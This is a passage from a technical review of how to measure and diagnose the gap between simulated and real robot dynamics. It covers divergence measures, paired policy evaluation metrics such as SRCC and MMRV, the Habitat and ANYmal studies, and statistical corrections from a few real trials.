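The physical error is 1 mm in every row, but the KL divergence falls by a factor of 10,000 between the second row and the last. For a nearly deterministic system, the KL divergence therefore depends mainly on how much noise the engineer assumed or added.

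KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. KL(target ‖ source) is infinite if a transition is possible in the target but impossible in the source, while a transition possible only in the source does not make it infinite. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Wasserstein distance instead because it is symmetric, always defined, and accounts for the geometry of the state space.

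A weakness of Wasserstein distance is that it depends on the arbitrary conversion between distances and angles mentioned earlier. It can also be the same for rare large errors and common small ones. If one push in a hundred sends the box 1 m too far, the Wasserstein distance is 1 cm, the same as if every push sent it 1 cm too far. Total variation is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second, but it is practical only if there are few enough outcomes to count.

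Reporting each quantity in its own units avoids the conversion problem. *FactoryBench* (2026) does this for 1,155 runs of a UR3 robot arm paired with simulated replays. On average, the joints were off by 3.65° and the tool's position by 13 mm. The median error in the tool's orientation was 2,605 milliradians, or about 149°. Six joints that are each off by a few degrees can turn the tool by a total of roughly 20°, so the orientation error, which a single combined score would have hidden, probably reflects different conventions for describing orientation rather than different physics.

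For a deterministic source, the one-step prediction error estimates the average Wasserstein distance, because the source assigns all its probability to the predicted state. If both environments are random, comparing one outcome from each overstates the gap. For example, two fair dice usually show different numbers even though their distributions are identical.

When the dynamics are random, Kong and colleagues estimate the distance from one recorded next state per state-action pair. They train one network to generate next states like the source's, and a second to move those states to where the target's next states lie. The root mean square distance moved is their estimate of the gap at a given state and action. To train the second network, they match source and target transitions by the distance between their next states, plus a penalty when the starting states or actions differ. The estimate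 converges to the true distance only as the penalty and the batch size go to infinity, so with limited target data it is an approximation that partly relies on transitions from neighbouring states.

### Estimating the probability ratio with two classifiers

Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the log ratio inside the KL divergence without modelling either environment. They mix source and target transitions and train two classifiers to predict which environment each transition came from. The transition classifier takes s, a and s' as input, and the state-action classifier takes only s and a.

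By Bayes' rule, the odds that the transition classifier should learn are

P(target|s,a,s') / P(source|s,a,s') = [ P_target(s'|s,a) / P_source(s'|s,a) ] × [ p(s,a|target) p(target) / ( p(s,a|source) p(source) ) ]

The left-hand bracket is the ratio of the dynamics. The right-hand bracket reflects how often each dataset contains this state and action, and how much data there is from each environment. It is also exactly the odds that the state-action classifier should learn. Dividing the transition classifier's odds by the state-action classifier's odds therefore leaves only the dynamics. In logarithms:

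log( P_target / P_source ) = log( P(target|s,a,s') / P(source|s,a,s') ) − log( P(target|s,a) / P(source|s,a) )

Suppose the transition classifier gives the target a probability of 0.1, and the state-action classifier gives it 0.5. The odds of the target are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, so the log ratio is log(1/9) − log(1) = −2.2. The transition is nine times as likely in the source as in the target. If both classifiers give 0.1, the log ratio is zero. The state and action are more common in the source data than in the target data, but the next state provides no further evidence of a difference.

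Without the state-action classifier, the estimate counts that second case as a dynamics gap. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed this classifier in tests on a simulated arm with a broken joint, their method, which learns from the corrected ratio, did considerably worse. The classifiers also need to see the action. They tested this in a grid world where "up" and "down" swapped effects in one place, using data collected by a random policy. With the actions hidden, the next states looked the same in both environments. An older method whose classifier did not see the action failed every time, while the method of Eysenbach and colleagues succeeded in 80% of trials.

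Averaging the log ratio over target transitions estimates KL(target ‖ source), so the method has the same problem as KL divergence in deterministic environments. If the source and target next states never overlap, a good enough classifier can separate them perfectly, and the estimated ratio grows towards infinity even if the states differ by only 1 mm. Eysenbach and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that the source dynamics must be random enough, and they suggest adding noise to them. They also add noise to the classifiers' inputs to keep the classifiers from memorizing the few target transitions. Too little or too much noise hurts performance. The estimates are therefore better for ranking transitions by how strongly they suggest a mismatch than for measuring the size of the gap, unless the noise level has a physical justification.

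### Distances in learned representations and in value

Comparing raw state variables may work poorly when there are many of them or when some matter more than others. PAR, the method that led on the running tasks of the ODRL benchmark, compares transitions in a learned representation instead. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*. They train one network to encode a state and another to encode a state and action, using only target data so that the encodings capture how the target behaves. They then encode source transitions and measure the distance between the encoding of the state and action and the encoding of the next state. A large distance suggests that the target would have responded differently.

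Lyu and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this deviation equals the KL divergence between the dynamics plus the difference in entropy, or spread, between the next states in the two environments. The two measures are therefore equal only if the entropies are equal, although Lyu and colleagues describe them as equivalent. The proof also assumes that the encoder gives each state-action pair a different code. An encoder that discarded friction-related details would break that assumption, and the measure would miss differences in friction.

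A large deviation can also mean that the encoders saw too little target data near that state, even if the dynamics are identical there. Testing the encoders on held-out target transitions shows how large the deviation is when there is no gap. The units are arbitrary, so deviations from different pairs of encoders are not comparable.

A distance weighted by value ignores everything except the effect on future reward:

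value-weighted gap = | E_source[V(s')] − E_target[V(s')] |

The value-weighted gap is the size of the term inside the value-difference identity, and Xu, Bai and colleagues use a version of it to decide which source data to keep. If the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, this gap is at most L times the Wasserstein distance, and it may be far smaller. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) recommends measuring the gap through a single function for tighter bounds and using Wasserstein distance for easier interpretation. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that guarding against every value function with a limited slope is equivalent to using Wasserstein distance.

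A gap measured with one value function applies only to one task and one policy. For the earlier box that slid 2 cm too far but stayed on the table, the measured gap is zero. It stays zero if the next task places the box at the edge, where the same error could make it fall. Errors can also cancel in the average if the source makes a good outcome and a bad one too likely and a mediocre one too unlikely. V is also an estimate, and if the engineer learned it in the source, it may be wrong exactly where the dynamics differ.

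### The ANYmal audit

Singh's audit covers most of these choices in one system. The simulator, called the Robotic World Model, predicts the robot's next state 50 times a second. At each horizon, Singh divided the absolute error in each of 45 quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, by that quantity's standard deviation, then averaged the results. An error of 0.4 means the predictions were off by 0.4 standard deviations on average.

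Such a number means little without a baseline, the error of a forecast so simple that any useful simulator should beat it. Singh's baseline forecast keeps the robot in its last recorded state. On the released recording of a walking robot, the developers' simulator had an error of 0.40 at 100 steps, compared with 0.80 for the baseline. The simulator may have trained on that recording, so its true error could be higher. Rounding its weights to 8 bits to save memory raised the error to 1.21, which is worse than the baseline.

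A simulator can still look accurate if it is compared with a weak baseline. The better of Singh's two training methods mispredicted the robot's position by 0.51 m over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 m. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error, 0.45 m.

Some of the comparisons reversed when the horizon changed. Such a network can be trained by giving it the true previous state at every step or by making it predict several steps from its own outputs. Singh also tested networks after removing 30% of their weights. "Skill" in the table is the share of the original network's advantage over the floor that the smaller copy keeps.

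| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error when trained on true states ÷ error when trained on its own outputs | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill left after removing 30% of the weights | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

Judged by one-step error alone, the worse training method would have looked better and the damaged copy would have passed. Networks trained on true states had no training on their own errors and tended to amplify them, while networks trained on eight or more of their own steps damped them. Across 57 trained networks, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher 100-step error. Eight-step error was a much better predictor of 100-step error.

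The released simulator's uncertainty estimates, taken from the disagreement among its five predictions, were also too small. At 100 steps, the disagreement tended to be larger where the errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within it, compared with the 68% expected of a calibrated standard deviation. To cover 68%, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368. A method that subtracts the disagreement from the reward can correct for a constant factor by scaling its penalty, but not for one that grows during the run.

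The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to be wrong together. The released code also feeds their average back to all of them at each step, which keeps them from drifting apart. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each horizon brought coverage within ten percentage points of 68%, though very large errors remained more common than predicted. The disagreement ranked errors well, but Singh's companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), reports that at 368 steps it did not clearly rank them better than the size of the change that the simulator itself predicts, which takes no extra computation.

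Simulators with low prediction error did not reliably produce policies that walked well. Of the 18 fine-tuned copies of the simulator, 13 produced mostly failing policies despite their greater accuracy. Singh also checked how well the three simulators with the lowest error on a given measure performed. When picked by one-step or eight-step error, all three were failures. Their average walking score was more than 0.5 below that of the three simulators with the best walking scores, which averaged 0.60 on a scale where the developers' own policy scores 0.94. The three picked by 368-step error averaged only 0.07 below the best three.

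A simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million transitions shows how much an accuracy measurement can fail to detect. The last column gives the share of simulated episodes in which the developers' trusted policy fell.

| Simulator | 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps | Trusted policy falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released by the developers | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
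| Trained from scratch | 0.087 | 0.124 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The trusted policy hardly ever fell in the physics model that supplied the test data, so 39% is badly wrong, yet none of the errors measured up to 100 steps revealed the problem. Running a trusted policy inside each simulator also gave the best ranking of the original and its 18 fine-tuned copies, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with walking. This was a secondary test, and all the copies came from the same simulator, so it may have measured little more than how far each had moved from the original. A team building its first simulator may also have no trusted policy to run.

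Prediction error is still useful for rejecting bad simulators. When Singh compressed the released simulator in eight ways, only the two lightest compressions still produced policies that walked, and these two had the lowest errors at one, eight and 100 steps. When the compressed and fine-tuned copies were pooled, ranking them by 100-step error agreed modestly with ranking them by walking, with a correlation of 0.47. Prediction error apparently helps little in choosing between simulators unless their accuracy differs greatly.

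### The policy behind the data

All these measures average over recorded states and actions, so they describe the gap only for the policy that produced the recording. Eysenbach and colleagues tracked this average while training a simulated arm with a joint that worked in the source but was broken in the target. For the first 100,000 steps they trained on the source's reward alone, and the log ratio of the arm's transitions fell steadily because the policy was learning to rely on that joint. They then added the log ratio to the reward as a penalty, and it rose again, coming close to zero after about a million steps. The measured gap therefore varied widely during training, even though the two environments never changed.

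A new policy can reach states and commands unlike any in the recorded data. In the ANYmal audit, only 13% of the walking speeds and turning rates requested during training were close to any in the recording. One policy trained in the simulators mostly stayed upright in the physics model, and the states and commands it reached were 1.9 times as far from the data as those of the developers' policy. The policies described earlier that always fell were much farther from the data.

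The remedy is to measure again as the policy changes and to collect some of the new data where the gap seems large. Kong and colleagues do this by choosing target actions with both a high estimated return and a high estimated gap. The gap estimate is a guess where nobody has collected data, so the chosen actions can be wrong at first, and deliberately visiting badly modelled states may be dangerous on real equipment.

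Before running the new policy in the target, an engineer can run it in the source and check how far its states and actions lie from the recorded ones. The old measurement probably still applies if they are close, but not if they are far away. Even when they are close, the policy may reach states in the target that it never reached in the source.

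## Measuring the gap from the scores of whole policies

Singh's audit showed that a simulator can predict recorded transitions well and still produce policies that fall over. Engineers can instead run the same policies in the source and the target and compare the final scores. This takes more work, because each score in the target requires many runs, but it directly tests whether the source can predict how well a policy will do in the target, or at least which of several policies will do best. If the scores differ, though, the comparison cannot show whether the dynamics are the cause.

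### Paired evaluation

A paired evaluation has five steps:

1. Choose several finished policies and stop training them. They should resemble the policies that the engineer will later want to judge.
2. List the starting conditions, such as the positions of the robot, the objects and the goal, and reproduce each one in both environments.
3. Use the same time limit and the same definition of success in both.
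4. Run every policy from every starting condition, several times if possible, because chance affects each run.
5. Average the scores for each policy, but keep the individual results, which are useful later for correcting the simulator's bias.

In step 4, each policy should choose its actions from what it observes in that environment. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) calls this closed-loop evaluation. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) instead gives a video-generating world model the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, and a language model judges whether the resulting video shows success. The policy then cannot react to the world model's errors. The actions may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that misses an object often reaches for it again.

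### The performance gap, SRCC and MMRV

The simplest comparison is each policy's performance gap, which is positive here if the simulator overestimated the policy's performance. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of a simulated surgical robot, averages these gaps over all paired evaluations and calls the result the mean bias error.

The sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC, measures whether policies with higher simulated scores also have higher real ones. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation across policies:

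SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here sᵢ and rᵢ are policy i's simulated and real scores, and s̄ and r̄ are their averages across policies. An SRCC of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) points out two weaknesses of this measure. It penalizes a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the simulator's scores are not linearly related to the real-world scores. And when the policies are about equally good, small random differences can change it drastically. Rank correlation fixes only the first problem, because it treats swapping two nearly equal policies in the ranking the same as swapping a good one and a bad one.

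The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. For each pair of policies, the violation is the difference between their real scores if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, so lower is better.

The table shows an invented example with three policies.

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score | Performance gap | Largest rank violation |
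|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

The SRCC is 0.66, the MMRV is 0.13 and the mean bias is only −0.02. An engineer who deploys the policy with the best simulated score would choose B, which scores 0.20 lower than A in deployment, even though these metrics might look acceptable.

That loss is worth reporting separately. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) calls it regret@1 and uses it to compare ways of choosing a policy from recorded data, without a simulator. The policies' ordinary prediction error had a correlation of −0.56 with their real scores (the correlation should be negative if lower error indicates a better policy), and choosing the policy with the lowest error led to a loss of 42.5 points. With an improved error measure, the correlation was −0.74 and the loss was zero.

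MMRV can be small despite such a loss when there are many policies. Adding seven policies that the simulator ranks correctly would lower the MMRV in the example to 0.04, but choosing B would still mean a loss of 0.20. MMRV also cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst real scores, so it is always small when the policies have similar real scores.

### The Habitat study

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) introduced the SRCC in *Sim2Real Predictivity* to test whether agents that did better in Habitat would also do better on a robot. Habitat is a simulator in which agents navigate 3D scans of buildings, and researchers had competed in it in a 2019 challenge.

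They trained nine agents by reinforcement learning in scans of other buildings, for 500 million steps each. The agents differed in their sensors (colour images, depth images or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used for training. Each agent had to reach a goal at a given distance and direction. At each step it could turn 30°, move forward 25 cm or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

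The paired runs used a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, each scanned into Habitat. Each agent drove every layout's five routes three times in the scan and three times on a real wheeled robot called LoCoBot. This gave 810 runs, half of them real. The real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total.

The SRCC for the success rate was only 0.18. Almost every agent succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while the real success rates varied widely, so the simulated rate could hardly distinguish good agents from bad ones. The SRCC was 0.60 for SPL, a score that gives a successful run less credit the longer its path. Ranking the agents by their SPL in simulation put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

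One reason was how Habitat handled collisions. When an agent drove into a wall, the simulator let it slide along the wall, and the agents had learned to exploit this to take shortcuts. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line, which could pass through the wall, so some paths counted as shorter than the shortest possible route. On LoCoBot, a bump sensor stopped the robot on contact, so it could not slide. The researchers looked for a cause because the SRCC was low, but they had to examine the agents' behaviour to find this dynamics gap.

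They then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. They did not retrain the agents or repeat the real runs. The best setting had no sliding and no noise.

| | Original settings | Retuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| MMRV, calculated from the published SPL scores | 0.11 | 0.04 |

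The agent with the best real SPL also came first in simulation under both settings. With the original settings it led by only 0.81 to 0.80, and after retuning by 0.70 to 0.64.

The improvement is probably real, because turning off sliding removes a known error, but its size is uncertain. Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and the same room on which they report the result. This inflates the SRCC, just as training inflates the score of the winning policy. A fair test would use new agents or a new room. The retuned simulator is also still unrealistic in one respect, because it leaves out the noise in a real robot's movements. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model, based on earlier measurements of the robot, did not match conditions in the room.

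### How well current simulators predict real scores

Most recent studies concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five of them on a real robot arm and in three conventional simulators: REALM, VLA-Arena and SIMPLER (Li and colleagues' simulator). The study changed the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and calculated the correlation between simulated and real scores separately for each kind of change.

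Two other projects each build a simulation of a specific real scene. *SimFoundry* (2026) builds it from a video, and *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs the robot's workspace.

Learned world models are an alternative to physics simulators. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran eight policies in a video-generating model and compared their scores with those on RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real trials. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its world model on recordings of a robot playing with objects on its own.

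| Source environment | Policies | Data | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 5 | 5 real and 20 simulated runs per policy, task and kind of change | 0.79 (average) | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 5 | Same | 0.73 (average) | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 5 | Same, but no changed objects | 0.40 (average) | 0.128 |
| *SimFoundry* | 3 to 5 per task | 7 tasks | 0.91 (average) | 0.018 |
| *DREAM* | 3 | 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 | 0 |
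| World model of Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated runs and the real leaderboard | 0.989 | Not given |
| World model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 matched sessions per policy | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| World model in *PlayWorld* | Several | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | 0.88 | Not given |

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between tests. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the wording of the instruction changed, but 0.24 when the images changed, and in the image test it ranked the policy that performed best in the real world fourth out of five. REALM had the highest average correlation, but REALM and VLA-Arena each ranked the best real-world policy first in three of the four tests.

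SIMPLER's low correlation contrasts with the strong one Li and colleagues reported in 2024 from about 1,500 episodes. They had built and tested SIMPLER for two other robots and for older policies, which may explain part of the difference. *AutoEval* (2025) had already found that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy. In simulation, one policy did very poorly at moving an eggplant to a sink, but it often succeeded on the real robot.

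Adapting the policies to the simulator can help. *A Practical Recipe* trained them briefly on data from REALM, which raised the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, although too much of this training made the simulator less informative. PolaRiS, an older system, normally adapts policies in this way. *SimFoundry* reports that when neither system adapted the policies, PolaRiS's average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's. However, the engineer then scores an altered policy in the simulator, and that policy may not behave like the original.

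A source can rank policies correctly and still give the wrong scores. In *DREAM*, the simulation ranked the three policies perfectly on both tasks, but most of its success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. World models often give scores that are too high. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, found slightly high scores on three of their four tasks. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces such overestimates to generated videos that show the robot holding an object it had failed to grasp. This mostly inflates the scores of weak policies, which fail more often. The paper's own model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

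Studies also differ in how closely they match the simulated conditions to the real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real scores for picking up objects, but the real scores came from 752 RoboArena tasks in other scenes. The correlation therefore shows that the simulator ranks policies in roughly the right order, not that it reproduces any particular scene.

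Most of the policies in these studies learned from real data, so they could not learn to exploit the source's errors as the Habitat agents did. A high correlation for these policies is therefore weak evidence about policies trained in the simulator itself. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a review, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Lyu and colleagues' benchmark also includes methods whose source scores did not predict their target scores.

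### Why a few widely spaced policies give a high correlation

The correlation depends on the policies as well as the simulator. Suppose each simulated score equals the real score plus an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, and the real scores have a standard deviation of d across policies. The expected pattern is then

correlation = d / √(d² + σ²)

If σ is 0.10 and the policies range from useless to excellent, with d at 0.30, the correlation is 0.95. If the policies are about equally good, with d at 0.05, the correlation drops to 0.45, even though the simulator's errors are the same size. Engineers usually need to choose between similar policies, so a correlation measured on very different ones makes the simulator look more useful than it will be.

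Some studies deliberately include policies of very different quality. Wang, Syed and colleagues tested half-trained versions of their policies along with the finished ones, and *BWM* (2026) reports results for five versions of one policy with different levels of skill. Such a spread does not guarantee a high correlation. For the five versions in *BWM*, the correlation with a reference simulator ranged from 0.48 to 0.99 depending on the world model, so the test could at least identify the worst models.

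Pooling several tasks has a similar effect, because some tasks are harder than others in both environments. Suppose policy A has real success rates of 0.90 on an easy task and 0.20 on a hard one, and policy B has 0.85 and 0.10. If the simulator gives A 0.85 and 0.10, and B 0.90 and 0.20, it ranks the two policies wrongly on both tasks, but the correlation between the four real scores and the four simulated ones is still 0.98.

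*WorldComposer* (2026) gets its correlation of 0.91 by pooling four policies across three tasks and several difficulty levels. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* pools 51 points, from three policies on 17 tasks, but also reports the correlation for each policy separately. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task for its correlation, but calculates the MMRV separately for each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot improve it.

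A high correlation can also arise because some policies are better almost everywhere. Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to look like spacecraft interiors, mines, disaster sites and other extreme places, and the simulated scores still correlated at 0.97 with the ordinary leaderboard. They conclude that the model could help test policies before deployment in such places. But no robot ran in a spacecraft, so the result does not show that the model predicts what would happen there. It suggests that simulated scores can reach a correlation of 0.97 without reproducing the conditions of the real test.

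These problems are worse when there are few policies. With three policies, a simulator that assigned scores at random would rank them correctly one time in six. If the scores were normally distributed, it would reach a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time. For a correlation of 0.79 across five policies, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.99. For Habitat's retuned success rate, with nine agents, the interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. Jeon and colleagues' interval is much narrower, from about 0.94 to nearly 1. However, these calculations treat the policies as independent, and successive versions of the same model are not.

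Running more trials does not solve this problem. *Critical Interval MSE* computes its confidence intervals by resampling the trials of a fixed set of policies. The intervals show how much the correlation might change if the researchers repeated the trials, but not how much it might change with other policies.

### How many real trials a score needs

Chance also affects each policy's score, so the cube-pushing policy's 19 successes in 25 real trials left a range of about 57% to 89% for its true success rate. If another policy succeeded in 15 of 25 trials, the difference of 16 percentage points would not be enough to show which policy was better.

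Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many trials. Measuring a success rate of 76% to within 5 percentage points takes about 280 trials, or 28 hours for a single policy at Habitat's six minutes per run. An engineer needs about 320 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 76% and 66%.

Many published comparisons use far fewer runs. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compares three policies using five real and eleven simulated runs per policy and task. It scores partial progress, which gives more information per run than recording only success or failure. If it had counted only successes, four successes in five runs would have been consistent with true success rates from about 38% to 96%.

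Random errors in the scores usually lower the correlation, so a low correlation may come from too few trials rather than a bad simulator. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they added trials. Repeating the same few starting conditions helps less than adding new ones. Habitat's 45 real runs per agent covered only 15 routes, so they provide less evidence about other routes than runs on 45 different routes would have.

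### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

If a simulator is biased, an engineer can measure the bias on a few paired runs and subtract it from a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. In its simplest form, the estimate is

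corrected score = average simulated score over many conditions + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired conditions

The second average is called the rectifier. Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on average over 1,000 simulated conditions. On another 60 conditions, which the engineer tests in both environments, it averages 0.75 in simulation and 0.62 in reality. The rectifier is 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13, and the corrected score is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67. This is higher than the real average of 0.62 because the policy's simulated score was lower on the 60 paired conditions than on the 1,000, which suggests that the 60 were harder than usual.

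The estimate is right on average, however biased the simulator is, if both sets of conditions are random samples of those the policy will face and the engineer has not tuned the simulator on the same paired runs. Such tuning would make the bias look smaller than it is.

The correction saves real trials only if the simulator predicts well enough which conditions are difficult for this one policy. With plenty of simulated runs, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, so the method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores. If the real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation across conditions must exceed 0.5. This correlation differs from the SRCC, which compares policies, so a simulator might rank ten policies perfectly and still fail to predict which objects any of them will drop.

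Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was π₀, a general-purpose model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. Each experiment used 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of additional trials in simulation.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation across conditions | Real trials saved |
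|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. More simulations would have added little, because the rectifier still depends on only 60 real trials. For π₀, the simulator correctly predicted that the hardest position would be difficult, but not which objects would be difficult in the other positions, so removing the hardest position removed most of the simulator's predictive power.

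To get even the higher correlations, Badithela and colleagues had to use the same random seeds in both environments and average each simulated score over many slightly different starting positions. They had too few models of the real objects, so they took additional simulated objects from a public collection and removed those with no real counterpart. The two sets are still not samples from the same source, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the results on the real robot.

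### Whether the closest simulator is always the best

Under prediction-powered inference, a simulator that matches reality more closely generally saves more trials. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, question whether this must hold for evaluation in general. They note that training across many wrong simulators often produces more robust policies, and propose that a varied collection of them could also help measure performance.

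Their method uses the simulators to decide how much weight each real trial should get:

1. Before a trial, each simulator in the collection predicts the average score and its variance. The method combines the predictions into an average m and a variance v.
2. The next trial gets a weight of λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1. Here τ is the current estimate of the real score, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.
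3. The engineer runs the trial and updates τ, the weighted average of all the real scores so far.
4. Simulators that predicted the result well gain influence over the next prediction.

They describe the weight as a bet that the next score will fall on the side of the current estimate that the simulators predict. They prove that the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the ordinary one exactly when the weights reduce the variance by more than the squared bias they introduce. They also track the wealth of the imaginary gambler who places these bets. If the simulators have no predictive advantage, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of finishing with at least 20 times the initial wealth, so large winnings are evidence that the simulators are informative.

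To test the method, they had a small robot arm move a bucket 102 mm, 119 times, and measured how far it landed from its intended position each time. In place of simulators, they used collections of invented probability distributions unrelated to robots. Most of these collections gave a more accurate estimate than the ordinary average, especially in later trials. A collection of 17 distributions skewed towards one end of the scale did not help. In another test, with a simulated humanoid as the target, ten simulators with the wrong physical parameters did worse than the invented distributions at first but better by the end.

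The robot test is weaker evidence than it appears, because its 90 sequences of 30 trials overlap. Mahboob and colleagues drew them all from the same 119 trials, which contain only about four independent sequences. They also used those 119 trials to calculate the true value. Separately, the practical version of the method isn't guaranteed to beat the ordinary average.

Any advantage seems to come from how the formula weights new trials. When the current estimate is close to the simulators' prediction, new trials get almost no weight, so the estimate tends to stay there. This helps if the prediction is close to the true score and hurts otherwise, which would explain why the skewed collection failed. The idealized version of the method did best in the tests, but it uses the true score as its prediction, and nobody knows the true score in practice.

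Mahboob and colleagues are therefore right that a simulator can help estimate a score without realistic physics, but it does need to predict the score reasonably well. This fits the value-difference identity, in which errors matter only if they affect value. For a deployment decision, prediction-powered inference has the advantage of providing a confidence interval, while the betting method provides only an estimate.

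## Finding which part of the dynamics is wrong

Replay errors and policy scores can show that a simulator is wrong, but to repair it, engineers also need to know which part is wrong. If a robot stops 10 cm past its goal, the real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, the motor may brake too weakly, or the command to stop may arrive late. To find the cause, engineers compare smaller and smaller parts of the system between the source and the target. They then correct the suspected part in the source and check whether policies do better in the target.

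### From a low score to a faulty component

The first step is to rule out causes outside the dynamics. To test perception, the engineer can run the policy on positions from an accurate tracking system instead of the robot's cameras. If performance recovers, the cameras were the problem. To test the reward, the engineer can record the states from a run in the target and score them with the source's reward code. If that score differs from the target's score for the same run, the reward functions differ.

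The second step is to replay identical commands in both environments, starting with the smallest part that can move by itself. The sequence might be one motor on a bench, a leg in the air, the whole robot hanging from a crane, the robot on the ground, and finally the robot handling an object. Each stage adds only a few components, so the first stage where the responses differ narrows the search. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) similarly separates how the robot responds to commands, how objects respond to the robot, and how well the task scores agree.

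A simulation can match a robot's body motion closely and still get the force under its feet wrong, so comparing only the motion can miss the fault. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot pitch its body up and down five times a second with one foot on a force plate, and compared it with four versions of its simulation. The error in the pitching speed was below 5% of its range in all four, but the error in the force under the foot was 27.1 N in the basic version and about 10 N in the two they had corrected.

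The third step is to change one component in the source, keep everything else fixed, retrain the policy and test it in the target. A quicker test is to run the failing policy in the changed source without retraining. If it fails there in the same way, the suspected fault can at least cause the failure.

Changing one thing at a time can miss faults that act together. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), a study of a flying robot that lands on wheels, the policy did not transfer until the simulator included both a 20 ms observation delay and the response of the motors. An engineer who tried either correction alone might have dismissed it. When several faults are likely, it is safer to make all the corrections first and then remove them one by one.

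### Physical causes and their symptoms

Aljalbout and colleagues match many common faults to the symptoms they produce. The last column of the table suggests a simple check for each.

| Fault in the source | Typical symptom in the target | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mass, friction or other parameter | Movements overshoot or undershoot | Replay commands at several speeds and loads |
| Idealized motors | Late, weak or jerky movements, especially at high speed | Compare the commanded torque with the delivered torque |
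| No battery model | Missing torque in forceful movements | Repeat a movement with a full and a nearly empty battery |
| Missing delay | Oscillation | Record when the sensor reads, the command leaves and the joint moves |
| Simplified contact | Slipping, unstable grasps, jammed parts | Repeat a movement with and without contact |
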